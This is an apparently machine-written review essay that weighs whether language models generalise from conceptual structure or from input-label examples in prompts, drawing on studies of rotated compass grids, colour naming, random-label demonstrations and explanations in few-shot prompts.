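# Whether language models generalise from conceptual structure more than from input-label examples

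## Three ways a prompt can teach a task, and the argument to be tested

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Large models such as GPT, Claude and Llama get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they repeatedly predict the next word across a very large body of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives examples of what a model can learn this way. It can learn that roses, dahlias and peonies are flowers from a sentence that lists them and ends in "flowers". It can learn that "big" and "enormous" belong on one scale from a sentence about a room that "wasn't just big" but enormous. Conceptual structure consists of relations like these, such as inclusion, opposition and distance, which let knowledge of one concept constrain another.

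A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. Many tasks can be written as next-word prediction. For example, to classify the sentiment of a sentence, one can add "Sentiment:" after it and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Most models in use today have also gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training on instructions paired with suitable responses, so a plain request usually works too.

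### From fine-tuning to few-shot prompting

Before 2020, people usually taught a pretrained model a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task to change its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that fine-tuning typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. People usually need only a short request or a couple of examples. The paper also warned that a model fine-tuned on narrow data can come to depend on features that happen to accompany the right answer in that data, and then do badly on out-of-distribution cases, meaning cases unlike those in the training data.

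The team at OpenAI wanted to see how well a very large model could do a task given only an instruction or a few examples. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights. It received every task as text, with no change to its weights. In the few-shot setting, the prompt held a few demonstrations, each an input with its answer, followed by a new input for the model to complete. The one-shot setting allowed one demonstration, and the zero-shot setting allowed only an instruction in ordinary language. Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" for doing a task from information in the prompt. OpenAI had tried the idea on a smaller scale with GPT-2, but the GPT-3 paper defined the settings and tested them systematically.

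GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left room for between 10 and 100 demonstrations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists a limit of 1,050,000 tokens, more than 500 times as large.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it can already perform (task recognition) or to learn a mapping it did not have (task learning). They thought the answer could vary by task. Translation has to be learned in pretraining, whereas unscrambling words or defining made-up ones seemed more likely to be learned from the demonstrations.

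Demonstrations are also only one way to convey a task. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) treat them as a fairly narrow case alongside instructions, role descriptions and explanations. They suggest looking separately at what a model learns, how the prompt presents it, and how the model then applies it. A small example shows how the presentation can vary while the other two stay fixed.

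### One task, three prompts

Suppose a hotel wants a model to sort guests' messages to the front desk into urgent and routine. The first prompt consists of four input-label pairs and a new message:

```
Message: Water is coming through the bathroom ceiling.
Label: urgent

Message: Could you send up two more pillows?
Label: routine

Message: My father has collapsed in room 212.
Label: urgent

Message: What time does breakfast end?
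Label: routine

Message: Can somebody let us out of the lift?
Label:
```

Each of the four messages, paired with its label, is a demonstration. The label space is the set of allowed labels, here "urgent" and "routine". The input-label mapping is the rule that assigns one of those labels to each message. The prompt contains the labels but not the rule, and more than one rule fits the four pairs. One is that a message is urgent if delay would make things worse. Another is that statements are urgent and questions are routine. A sorter using the second rule would wrongly label the message about the guests in the lift "routine".

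The second prompt drops the pairs and names a familiar concept:

```
Say whether this message to a hotel's front desk is urgent or routine.

Message: Can somebody let us out of the lift?
Label:
```

This is a zero-shot prompt. It has the same label space but no labelled examples, so the model has to rely on the concept of urgency it already has. That is enough if the hotel uses "urgent" the way most people do. But if the hotel also treats every noise complaint as urgent, the instruction doesn't include that rule.

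The third prompt restores the four pairs and adds a reason to each:

```
Message: Water is coming through the bathroom ceiling.
Label: urgent
Why: The damage spreads until someone turns the water off.

Message: Could you send up two more pillows?
Label: routine
Why: Nobody comes to harm if the pillows arrive late.

Message: My father has collapsed in room 212.
Label: urgent
Why: He may die if help is slow.

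Message: What time does breakfast end?
Label: routine
Why: Nothing gets worse while the guest waits for an answer.

Message: Can somebody let us out of the lift?
Label:
```

An explanation is text that gives the reason an input has its label, or the rule that covers the cases. All four explanations here are about harm from delay, not grammar, so the grammatical rule still fits the labels but no longer the whole prompt.

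Explanations are easy to confuse with worked reasoning, also called chain of thought, which is the intermediate steps written out before an answer. In the third prompt, each reason follows its label, so the model can label the last message immediately. If the reasons came first, the model would write its own reason before the label, and any improvement might come from that writing rather than from the explanations in the prompt. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) compares prompts with and without explanations, and includes a version in which the model has to explain before it predicts.

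Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, supply a compact notation. Write the demonstrations as pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), the new input as x and the label space as C. With demonstrations, the prediction is the label y in C that has the highest value of

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x).

Without them, the prediction is the label with the highest P(y | x), and an instruction, if there is one, goes in front of x. Explanations e₁ to eₖ simply lengthen the condition:

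P(y | x₁, y₁, e₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, eₖ, x).

Min and colleagues also distinguish four aspects of demonstrations that might help a model: the input-label mapping, the label space, the kind of input text, and the format, in which inputs and labels alternate. Randomly reassigning the labels on the four hotel messages would remove the mapping but keep the kind of text and the format. The label space would also stay the same if both labels still appeared.

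### The argument

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's guide to its current Claude models, advises stating reasons in prompts. It contrasts a flat ban on ellipses with a version explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and cannot pronounce them. The guide comments that "Claude can generalize from the explanation". The same explanation also rules out emoji and tables, which the ban does not mention. The guide recommends examples too, chiefly for steering format, tone and structure. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), a post by staff member Thariq Shihipar, is less enthusiastic about examples. Shihipar writes that, with the newest models, examples of how to use a tool confine the model to "a certain exploration space". This advice comes from a developer's working experience with its own products,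 so it is a reason to run a test, not a test result.

An argument that would justify explaining as well as showing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models hold conceptual structure that extends from a concept they have met in a prompt to related concepts that the prompt leaves out.
2. Input-label pairs alone add little beyond the format and the label space.
3. An explanation supplies what the pairs leave out.
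4. Therefore, people who write prompts should supply explanations alongside examples.

The third premise depends on the first. "Nobody comes to harm if the pillows arrive late" helps with the lift only if the model already connects being stuck in a lift with harm. But the more the model already knows about urgency, the less an explanation can add, and the word "urgent" may be enough by itself. The argument is therefore most likely to hold when the model has the concepts it needs to use a reason, but the pairs leave it unclear which concept the prompt's author meant. Replacing "urgent" and "routine" with "A" and "B" would put the hotel's task in this position. The bare instruction would then be useless, and the model would have to infer the task from the pairs alone unless explanations came with them.

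### What would count against it

If premise 1 is true, a model should succeed on concepts that the prompt never taught. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, test this kind of prediction by showing a model what "left" means in a small grid written out as text and then asking about "right". Failure on "right" would count against the premise, but success would not be enough to support it, since the model may have seen labelled grids in its training data. Their remedy starts from a person lost in the woods who, once told which way is north, knows where south is. If the guide had mistakenly pointed east and called it north, the person would make the same inference but take west to be south. Patel and Pavlick therefore add rotated worlds, where every direction word has a new referent but the relations among the words stay the same, and random worlds,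 where those relations break. A model that uses the relations should do about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, and badly in the random ones. A sharp drop under rotation would suggest that the model relied on memorised associations, and good scores in the random worlds would mean that its success did not depend on the relations.

Premise 2 can be tested directly by comparing correct labels with random ones and changing nothing else. Min and colleagues found that random labels barely hurt the performance of the models of their day, and Jurafsky and Martin now teach that demonstrations seem to help mainly by showing the task and the output format. Output that follows the pairs even where they conflict with what the model learned in pretraining would count against the premise. If the hotel's labels are swapped, so that the burst pipe is "routine" and the pillows are "urgent",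 a model that takes only the label space and the format from the prompt will still label the lift message "urgent", while one that has learned the swapped mapping will label it "routine". Labels and rules that the model cannot have met before give a stricter test, because the model cannot rely on pretraining for the mapping. Steady gains over hundreds of pairs would also count against the premise, because a handful is enough to show the format and the label space.

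Min and colleagues distinguish a strict sense of learning, capturing the input-label correspondence in the demonstrations, from a broad one that includes adjusting to the inputs, the labels and the format. Premise 2 denies only strict learning, so it could be true even if demonstrations are very useful. According to Min and colleagues, Reynolds and McDonell argued in 2021 that demonstrations merely locate a task the model can already do and are therefore unnecessary. Min and colleagues agree that demonstrations only locate the task, but still regard them as the easiest and least ambiguous way to prompt.

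On premise 3, *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) describes bare input-label data as the minimum supervision for a task. Explanations and similar data can improve on it in two ways. They can provide information that is neither in the inputs nor stored in the model's weights, such as the fact that this hotel has no plumber on site after ten at night. They can also specify the task further, as the remarks about harm from delay do. Lampinen and colleagues make a similar point about ambiguous examples, where an explanation could narrow down what the model infers. The premise would be doubtful if deleting the explanations left accuracy unchanged. It would be equally doubtful if explanations attached to the wrong messages, or unrelated sentences of the same length, helped as much as the real ones, because the content of the explanations would then make no difference.

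The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true. One sentence stating the rule, with no pairs, might work as well as four explained pairs. A carelessly chosen explanation might also make the model's answers worse. For example, if the only explanation in the prompt were about water spreading through the building, the model might treat a medical emergency as routine. Testing the recommendation therefore requires prompts with only pairs, with only explanations and with both, as well as a prompt that fills the space the explanations would take with more pairs.

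### More than, by what measure

That last comparison matters because "more than" has no meaning until examples and explanations are measured in the same unit. One option is to compare accuracy on untaught cases between prompts with the same number of tokens. The four demonstrations in the hotel prompt total 38 words and the four explanations 39, so four explained pairs should be compared with about eight bare ones. Eight pairs could include an urgent question and a routine statement, which would eliminate the grammatical rule without any explanation. Matching prompts by number of demonstrations would give the explained version about twice as much text. Matching them by the author's effort would probably favour bare pairs, since a label takes less time to write than a reason.

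Tokens that the model writes should be counted separately from those it reads. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $50 per million output tokens, so a reason costs five times as much per token when the model writes it as when the model reads it.

The choice of untaught cases can also decide the result. If most urgent messages in the test set are statements, a model that follows the grammatical rule will score nearly as well as one that has learned the task, and only cases like the lift will separate them. Patel and Pavlick distinguish two kinds of generalisation: recognising a taught concept in a new grid, and naming a concept that the prompt never showed. Extra pairs might help more with the first and explanations with the second, and a single overall accuracy figure would hide that difference. The comparison should also include the score on the bare instruction,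 because only the gain over that score is due to the pairs or explanations.

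## Conceptual structure: whether teaching "left" also teaches "right"

The conceptual structure of a domain is the set of relations among its concepts, regardless of what each word refers to. On a compass, for example, south is opposite north, east is a quarter turn clockwise from north, and northeast is halfway between north and east.

Word association is weaker. "North" often appears near "south" in text, but it also often appears near "wind", so closeness alone doesn't show which words are opposites. A model with only word associations would probably answer a question about directions with a direction word, but often the wrong one.

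Grounding ties a word to a thing, such as "north" to the direction in which a compass needle points. A model trained only on text has never met the needle, though it may have read a great deal about how the directions relate. A little notation makes the difference between structure and grounding exact. Let g(w) be the place to which the word w refers, and let d be the distance between two places. As far as distance goes, two groundings g and h share a structure if

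d(g(a), g(b)) = d(h(a), h(b))

for every pair of words a and b. Turning the whole compass by 90 degrees changes what every word refers to but leaves every distance as it was. Shuffling the words at random changes many of the distances. Mathematicians call two arrangements with the same structure isomorphic.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that relations of this kind make up much of a word's meaning. They are responding to Bender and Koller's thought experiment, in which an octopus eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. The octopus could not pick out a coconut, though, because it has never connected the word with the thing. Bender and Koller conclude that training on text alone cannot give a model meaning.

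Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference cannot determine meaning in general. "Justice" is meaningful without an object to point at. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be too small to see, and people would still call it a stamp as long as somebody paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, "stamp" gets its meaning from its relations to concepts such as "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and they accept that models capture human concepts imperfectly.

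If they are right, a model trained only on text could have the relations that premise 1 requires. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model has these relations and uses them when they are relevant to a prompt.

### Colour words in models that have never seen colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for colour relations inside three text-only models. They used a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. From the answers, they placed 18 common colour words in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They computed how similar every pair of colours was in CIELAB, then did the same with the vectors, or lists of numbers, by which the models represent the 18 words. Finally, they measured how closely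 the two sets of similarities ranked the pairs in the same order. A score of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

With the words in ordinary sentences, the best layer of a model called BERT scored 0.26, a modest but statistically significant correlation that disappeared when the team shuffled the colours. FastText, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and counts of which words occur near each other scored up to 0.17. In a second test, which fitted a linear map from the word vectors to the colour coordinates, BERT and a similar model called ELECTRA were also only slightly ahead of the simpler methods. So word co-occurrence alone captures some of the structure of colour. Conceptual structure and word association may therefore have the same origin in text, and the difference between them is in what they allow a model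 to infer.

These measurements cannot show whether a model uses the relations when it answers a question. To test that, researchers have to teach the model part of a domain and ask it about the rest.

### Teaching part of a domain

Patel and Pavlick did this in three domains. Two use grid worlds, which are tables with one to eight rows and columns, filled with zeros except for a single 1. The position of the 1 illustrates either one of six spatial terms (left, right, up, down, top, bottom) or one of eight compass directions. The third domain has 367 colour names, each paired with its RGB code, three numbers that give the amounts of red, green and blue.

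The team tested four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3, with 175 billion. The models learned only from examples in the prompt. A compass prompt might demonstrate north, east and northeast, and the test would then cover directions such as south, west and southwest. A colour prompt always contained the three primary and three secondary colours, along with 57 others close to one of those six. A model might therefore see mainly shades of red and then have to name shades of blue.

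Each test took place in the true world, in rotated worlds and in a random world. The compass shows how these differ. Here are the true arrangement and the same arrangement after a quarter turn clockwise:

```
True                                Rotated

northwest   north   northeast       southwest   west   northwest
west          .     east            south        .     north
southwest   south   southeast       southeast   east   northeast
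```

A prompt for the rotated world could include these demonstrations:

```
World:
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 1.]
[0. 0. 0.]
Answer: north

World:
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 1. 0.]
Answer: east

World:
[0. 0. 0.]
[1. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
Answer:
```

In the last grid, the 1 is at the left edge. A model that has memorised how maps usually look will answer "west". A model that uses the relations can infer that the answer is "south", because the left edge is opposite the right edge, which is north here. If the 1 were at the top, opposite the east edge, the answer would be "west".

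In a random world, north might be at the right edge, east in the top left corner and northeast at the bottom. South could be in any of the five remaining places, and knowing that it is the opposite of north doesn't help to locate it. For the rotated worlds, Patel and Pavlick turned the compass by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and averaged the results. They rotated the colour codes in the same way and swapped the two spatial terms in each pair.

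The table gives GPT-3's scores on untaught concepts. Top-1 counts a success only if the model's most probable answer is right, and top-3 counts one if any of its three most probable answers is right. The last column gives the paper's baseline score for picking a word at random from the domain.

| Domain | Score | True | Rotated | Random | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms | Top-1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
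| Spatial terms | Top-3 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Compass directions | Top-1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Compass directions | Top-3 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Colours | Top-1 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Colours | Top-3 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Rotation made almost no difference to the scores, and random labels cut them by half or more. Premise 1 predicts this pattern. However, the scores were low. GPT-3's first answer on the compass was wrong about seven times in ten, although 98% of its answers across the tests were words from the right domain. This suggests that it was much better at associating words with a domain than at using the relations between them.

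The paper's text gives a higher figure for colour, more than 40% top-1 accuracy, which is not in its main table. The figure matches an appendix table with scores of 0.42, 0.41 and 0.14 in the true, rotated and random worlds. Those scores come from an easier test, in which the taught colours were a random sample from the whole range. An untaught colour then probably has taught neighbours on several sides, so the model can interpolate between them. Extending from reds to blues is a closer test of premise 1, and the model scores 0.23 on it.

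The GPT-2 models failed on untaught concepts, with top-1 scores from 0.06 to 0.14 in the true world. They did no better on directions the prompt had taught, scoring between 0.08 and 0.13 when only the grid was new. Their failure on "right" is therefore weak evidence about their conceptual structure, since they had not learned "left" either.

### Whether guessing could explain the scores

If the prompt taught three of the eight directions, random guessing among the other five would be right 20% of the time, without any knowledge of how the directions relate. GPT-3 scored 30%, which is only slightly better. Three different guesses among the five would include the right answer 60% of the time, the same as GPT-3's top-3 score. The paper's baseline of 0.13 is the chance that a single guess from all eight words is right, so it makes the top-3 results look better than they are.

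The results in the random worlds count against this explanation. If GPT-3 were only naming unused words, its answers would not depend on the position of the 1, so it should do equally well in every world. But its compass score fell to 0.08 in the random world, below what picking randomly from all eight directions would give.

But random labels seem to have disrupted the whole task, not just the inference from taught words to untaught ones. When Patel and Pavlick taught all eight directions and changed only the grid, GPT-3 scored 0.43 in the true world, 0.46 in the rotated worlds and 0.18 in the random one. Orderly labels may have prompted GPT-3 to offer unused direction words while random labels did not, with the relations between directions contributing little. Counting which wrong words GPT-3 gave for each position would help to settle this. Its errors should cluster on neighbouring directions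 if it was using the relations imperfectly, and spread evenly over the unused directions if it was guessing.

Patel and Pavlick measured the distance between the colour GPT-3 named and the correct colour. The average was 96, against 175 for a random colour name, and typical errors were near misses such as "wine" for dark red. About 300 colour names were left untaught, so blind guessing would almost never produce the right one. *Representation in large language models*, a philosophical paper from 2025, cites the colour results as evidence that the model had learned the structure of colour space, which let it place new colour names by their relations to others.

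The scoring rule weakens this evidence. An answer counted as correct if it was part of the right name, so "red" was fully correct for "deep tuscan red". Every colour prompt taught the word "red", so a model could be marked correct on an untaught colour by repeating a word it had been taught. GPT-3 scored 0.11 in the random world, which is a more realistic baseline than blind guessing. Against that baseline, preserving the relations raised the score by about ten percentage points in the rotated worlds.

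Patel and Pavlick also scored the answers by exact match. The random world still had the lowest scores in every domain, but GPT-3's true-world scores fell to 0.09 for spatial terms, 0.10 for compass directions and 0.19 for colours. The spatial and compass scores are below the random-pick baseline. Extra text after a correct answer might explain part of the fall, but exact matching lowered the score for taught compass directions much less, from 0.43 to 0.38.

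The paper reports identical spatial figures for two different tests. According to its appendix, one of these tests taught every term but one, then asked about the taught terms as well as the missing one. The 0.28 for spatial terms may therefore combine results for taught and untaught terms, so the compass and colour results are better evidence. They support premise 1, but only a weak version of it for GPT-3, in which relations raise the odds of a right answer without making one likely.

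### What the examples did in the same experiment

The taught cases were themselves input-label pairs, and GPT-3 needed them to apply the conceptual structure, so the experiment cannot show that structure matters more than examples. Without demonstrations, GPT-3 gave the right colour name for an RGB code 7.3% of the time, and the models tended to respond to a grid by writing more grids. Five demonstrations were too few for the models to learn the task, and performance levelled off after about 20 for spatial terms and 60 for colours.

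Patel and Pavlick taught GPT-3 only north, south, east and west, then asked it about the four directions in between. The relation is simple, since "northeast" combines the names of the two directions it lies between. GPT-3 scored 0.12 in the true world and 0.10 in the random one, so the relations barely helped. When the prompt included some compound directions, GPT-3 could name others that were not in the prompt. It probably did badly with the first prompt because all four labels were single words, and it kept to single-word answers. If so, the examples limited which answers GPT-3 would give, and the relations could only help it choose among those.

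*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the same study that the structure learned from text "is isomorphic to that of the grounded domain". This claim is stronger than an accuracy of 0.30 can support. Patel and Pavlick themselves wrote that the two spaces "might be nearly isomorphic".

### Applying relations that the prompt states outright

A model might know how a rotated compass works and still fail to use it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an instruction and no demonstrations. Each prompt described an altered compass, gave the positions of three objects in compass terms, and asked for their coordinates. An answer counted only if all three were right. To check whether the models understood the altered compass, the team also asked them to state the new directions.

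GPT-4 passed that check every time when told to think step by step. When it had to use the directions to solve problems, it got 98% right with the normal compass, but only 24% after a 90-degree turn, 9% after 180 degrees and 13% after 270 degrees. It also got 13% right when the directions were rearranged at random, so preserving the relations between them brought no consistent advantage. Accuracy fell least, to 71%, when north and south were swapped. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had seen that arrangement before, because some plotting software has a vertical axis that runs downwards.

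This looks like the opposite of Patel and Pavlick's result, in which rotation barely affected GPT-3's performance, but the tasks differ. GPT-3 had to name a position after seeing about 20 labelled grids, whereas GPT-4 had to apply an unfamiliar convention through several steps, given only a description of it. Demonstrations might have helped GPT-4. In the same paper, 16 worked demonstrations raised its accuracy at adding two-digit numbers in base 9 from 39% to 88%, although its accuracy in base 10 was close to 100% with or without them. The compass result matters for premise 3 because it shows that a model can repeat a stated rule perfectly and still not follow it.

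Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, tested 28 models newer than GPT-4 on questions about compass directions, each set in a short scenario. Even the models trained to reason at length before answering got some questions wrong. The benchmark uses the standard compass, so it measures how reliably models handle familiar directions but cannot show whether they use the relations between directions or memorised conventions.

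Putting "left" in a prompt also differs from training a model on "left". Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which one action always undoes another, as a step right undoes a step left. They trained small networks on 95% of the moves and tested them on the rest, all of which could be inferred from the moves they had seen. Networks that learned to predict each next state scored no better than chance. Across the kinds of world in the study, 64% of the errors were consistent with the two actions being the same, as if "right" meant "left". When training hid the intermediate states, so that networks had to combine two moves themselves, accuracy on the unseen moves rose to at least 93%.

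Unlike GPT-3, these networks had no earlier knowledge of left and right. Their failure shows that a network can fit many examples of a relation without learning the relation. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that pretrained models easily reverse a relation when the relevant facts are in the context window, but often cannot when they learned the facts during training.

### Whether the relations hold from one task to the next

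Human concepts are stable in a way that none of these tests examines. People who judge a crocodile to be more like a lizard than a hammer will also list more features that crocodiles and lizards share. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, asked whether the same is true of models. They took 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians, and estimated how similar each was to the others in three ways:

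- Listing features: people or models named the features of each concept, and a second step checked which features applied to which concepts.
- Comparing three words: they chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- Rating pairs: they scored the similarity of two concepts from 1 to 7.

Each task produces a map in which similar concepts are close together. The team rotated and rescaled one map to fit another as closely as possible, then calculated how much of the variation in distances they shared. The human maps agreed closely, even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other judgements came from Americans some years later. The maps from features and three-word comparisons shared 96% of the variation, those from features and ratings shared 84%, and those from comparisons and ratings shared 72%.

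GPT-3's maps agreed less well with one another. The map from its pair ratings accounted for less than half the variation in either of the other two. It also matched the human maps poorly, sharing 14% to 51% of their variation, whereas GPT-3's feature map shared 78% to 89%. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model may have no stable conceptual core, and that the structure of its concepts may depend on the question.

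The results may also reflect a narrower problem with how GPT-3 used a rating scale. Its feature map and its three-word map shared 72% of their variation, which equals the lowest figure for people. Most of the incoherence came from the pair ratings, where the model had to rate similarity on a seven-point scale. A model that used the scale badly would produce a poor map even if its concepts were sound. Asking for worked reasoning brought the models' maps closer to the human ones but made only some models more consistent with themselves. The study also covers only 30 concepts from two categories, a small part of what people know.

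The findings of Suresh and colleagues are compatible with those of Patel and Pavlick, because a model can extend a relation within one prompt and still express different relations when the task changes. Someone writing prompts therefore can't assume that a model which succeeds with "left" and "right" in labelled grids will treat them as opposites when it writes directions for a visitor.

### Newer models

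None of the later studies considered here repeats the rotated grids or runs all three of Suresh and colleagues' tasks, but several measure something similar. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave the three-word comparison to 77 open models, collecting 35,000 judgements about 128 everyday objects from each. Instruction-tuned models matched people more closely, while the number of weights made little difference. Because the study used only one task, it can measure agreement with people but not consistency across tasks.

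In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models freely listed properties of abstract concepts and, in a separate task, rated words on 14 named dimensions, such as emotion, morality and space. Larger models gave ratings much closer to human ones, but their free lists showed no such improvement, so how human-like a model's concepts appear still depends on the task. The result also suggests that models have knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers unless the prompt names the relevant dimension. An explanation might help by naming it.

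*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more basic inconsistency. Models produced an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, or a deliberate non-example, then judged in a separate query whether their own output fitted the concept. Incoherence scores, where lower is better, varied widely across models and domains, from 0.02 to 0.64. At the low end, a model's judgements were almost always consistent with what it had produced.

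The best recent evidence for stable relations between concepts comes from *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The team gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 descriptions of objects and asked it for the word each one described, with between 1 and 120 demonstrations in the prompt. For each number of demonstrations, they recorded the model's internal representations of the concepts and compared the relations among them with those formed after 120. The correlation was 0.80 after one demonstration and 0.97 after 24. Accuracy rose from 79.5% to 89.5% over the same range, and further demonstrations added little. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) likewise finds that the representations of a concept in different contexts keep consistent relations to one another.

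Xu and colleagues also tried to mislead Llama 3 by including in the prompt the description they were about to ask about, paired with a meaningless label such as a capital letter. When this was the only demonstration, the model copied the label. As they added correct demonstrations for other objects, it increasingly gave the real word. No demonstration contained that word, so the model must have known it already. The added demonstrations made it clearer that the task was to name the object described.

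## What input-label pairs contribute to a prompt

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the added demonstrations mainly helped Llama 3 identify the task. According to premise 2, input-label pairs rarely do much more. Researchers have tested this premise by damaging one part of the demonstrations at a time and measuring how much the model's performance drops.

### The four components of a demonstration

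Min and colleagues distinguish four components. The table below shows the first two demonstrations of the hotel prompt with each component changed in turn. The new message, about the guests in the lift, stays the same.

| Component changed | First demonstration | Second demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| None | Water is coming through the bathroom ceiling. → urgent | Could you send up two more pillows? → routine |
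| Input-label mapping | Water is coming through the bathroom ceiling. → routine | Could you send up two more pillows? → routine |
| Kind of input | The museum sold its last steam engine in 1974. → urgent | Rye grows on poorer soil than wheat. → routine |
| Label space | Water is coming through the bathroom ceiling. → lantern | Could you send up two more pillows? → violin |
| Format | Water is coming through the bathroom ceiling. | Could you send up two more pillows? |

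Two coin tosses chose the labels for the changed mapping, and both came up "routine". With two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, and here the pillows happened to get the right one.

Changing the mapping affects no other component, but each of the remaining changes affects more than one. Replacing the messages with unrelated sentences, such as one about rye, also destroys the mapping, because those sentences have no correct label. Using random words as labels destroys it too. Min and colleagues therefore compared both of these prompts with ones whose labels were already random, so that any further loss came from the new inputs or the new words. Deleting the labels removes both the label space and the pairing, so they compared that prompt with one that kept the pairing but used random words as labels.

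### What each component is worth

The experiments covered six models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. Min and colleagues ran each of them in two ways, which is why they count 12 models. The direct method picks the most probable label after the input. The channel method puts each label before its input, then picks the label y that gives the new input x the highest probability:

P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y).

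For the hotel, the direct method uses the probability of "urgent" after the message about the lift, and the channel method uses the probability of that message after "urgent".

The team used 16 demonstrations per prompt and 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice. To save money, they ran the two largest models on only six datasets. They scored multiple choice by accuracy and classification by F1, which combines the share of a class's members that a model identifies with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. This report gives both scores out of 100.

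| Change to the demonstrations | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Random labels instead of correct ones | 0–5 (average 2.6 in classification, 1.7 in multiple choice) |
| Sentences from an unrelated source instead of real inputs | 3–16, with one exception |
| Random English words instead of real labels | 5–16 with the direct method, 0–2 with the channel method |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | All or nearly all of the benefit of demonstrations |

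The input-label mapping contributed the least. Using random words as labels hurt the direct method more because it has to generate a label, while the channel method only conditions on labels.

The other components helped only when the prompt kept the format of inputs paired with labels. Inputs without labels were no better than an empty prompt, but inputs paired with random English words kept 75% to 87% of the benefit under the channel method. MetaICL is a version of GPT-2 with extra training on many tasks presented as demonstrations. Under the direct method, it kept 95% of its benefit in classification when the demonstrations were random sentences with random labels. It is also the exception in the table, where random labels lowered its score by less than one point. Min and colleagues suggest that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use the simplest features of a prompt and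 ignore the rest.

Adding demonstrations beyond about eight helped little, whether the labels were correct or random. This fits premise 2, since each extra correct pair should have made the mapping clearer if the model were learning it from the pairs. The result also suggests that someone with unlabelled messages could label them at random and get nearly the benefit of real demonstrations.

Wrong labels did sometimes hurt performance. In a task with two labels, making every label wrong consistently reverses the correct rule, so a model that learned the mapping would give reversed answers. MetaICL kept at least 92% of its benefit when every label was wrong, but GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Several models using the direct method were also barely better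 than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even when every label was correct. These models had almost no accuracy to lose, so their small losses are weak evidence about whether they use the mapping.

### When correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that the averages concealed large effects. They repeated the experiment with the direct method on 17 classification datasets, measured accuracy instead of F1, and varied the percentage s of correct labels in the demonstrations. Then they fitted a straight line,

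accuracy = β₀ + β₁s,

and called the slope β₁ the sensitivity. Its average was 0.309, which means that accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every percentage point of labels they made wrong. If the labels are random and there are only two of them, half will be wrong, and a slope of 0.309 then implies a loss of about 15 points. Min and colleagues reported 2.6.

A second measure relates the value of correct labels to the value of having demonstrations at all:

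(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations).

If a model scored 80 with correct labels, 70 with random ones and 50 with none, the ratio would be 10/30, so a third of the benefit would depend on the mapping. If premise 2 is true, the ratio should be close to zero. Yoo and colleagues found that the ratio and the sensitivity varied widely between datasets. They also found that the datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1 were the ones where the models struggled to do the task at all.

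The highest sensitivity, 0.815, was on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. Part of that gap may come from the dataset's unequal class sizes rather than the input-label mapping. Reversing the labels also reverses which one appears most often in the prompt, so a model that tends to predict the more common label would do very badly. Yoo and colleagues checked this by balancing the labels in the demonstrations for the unequal datasets. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX.

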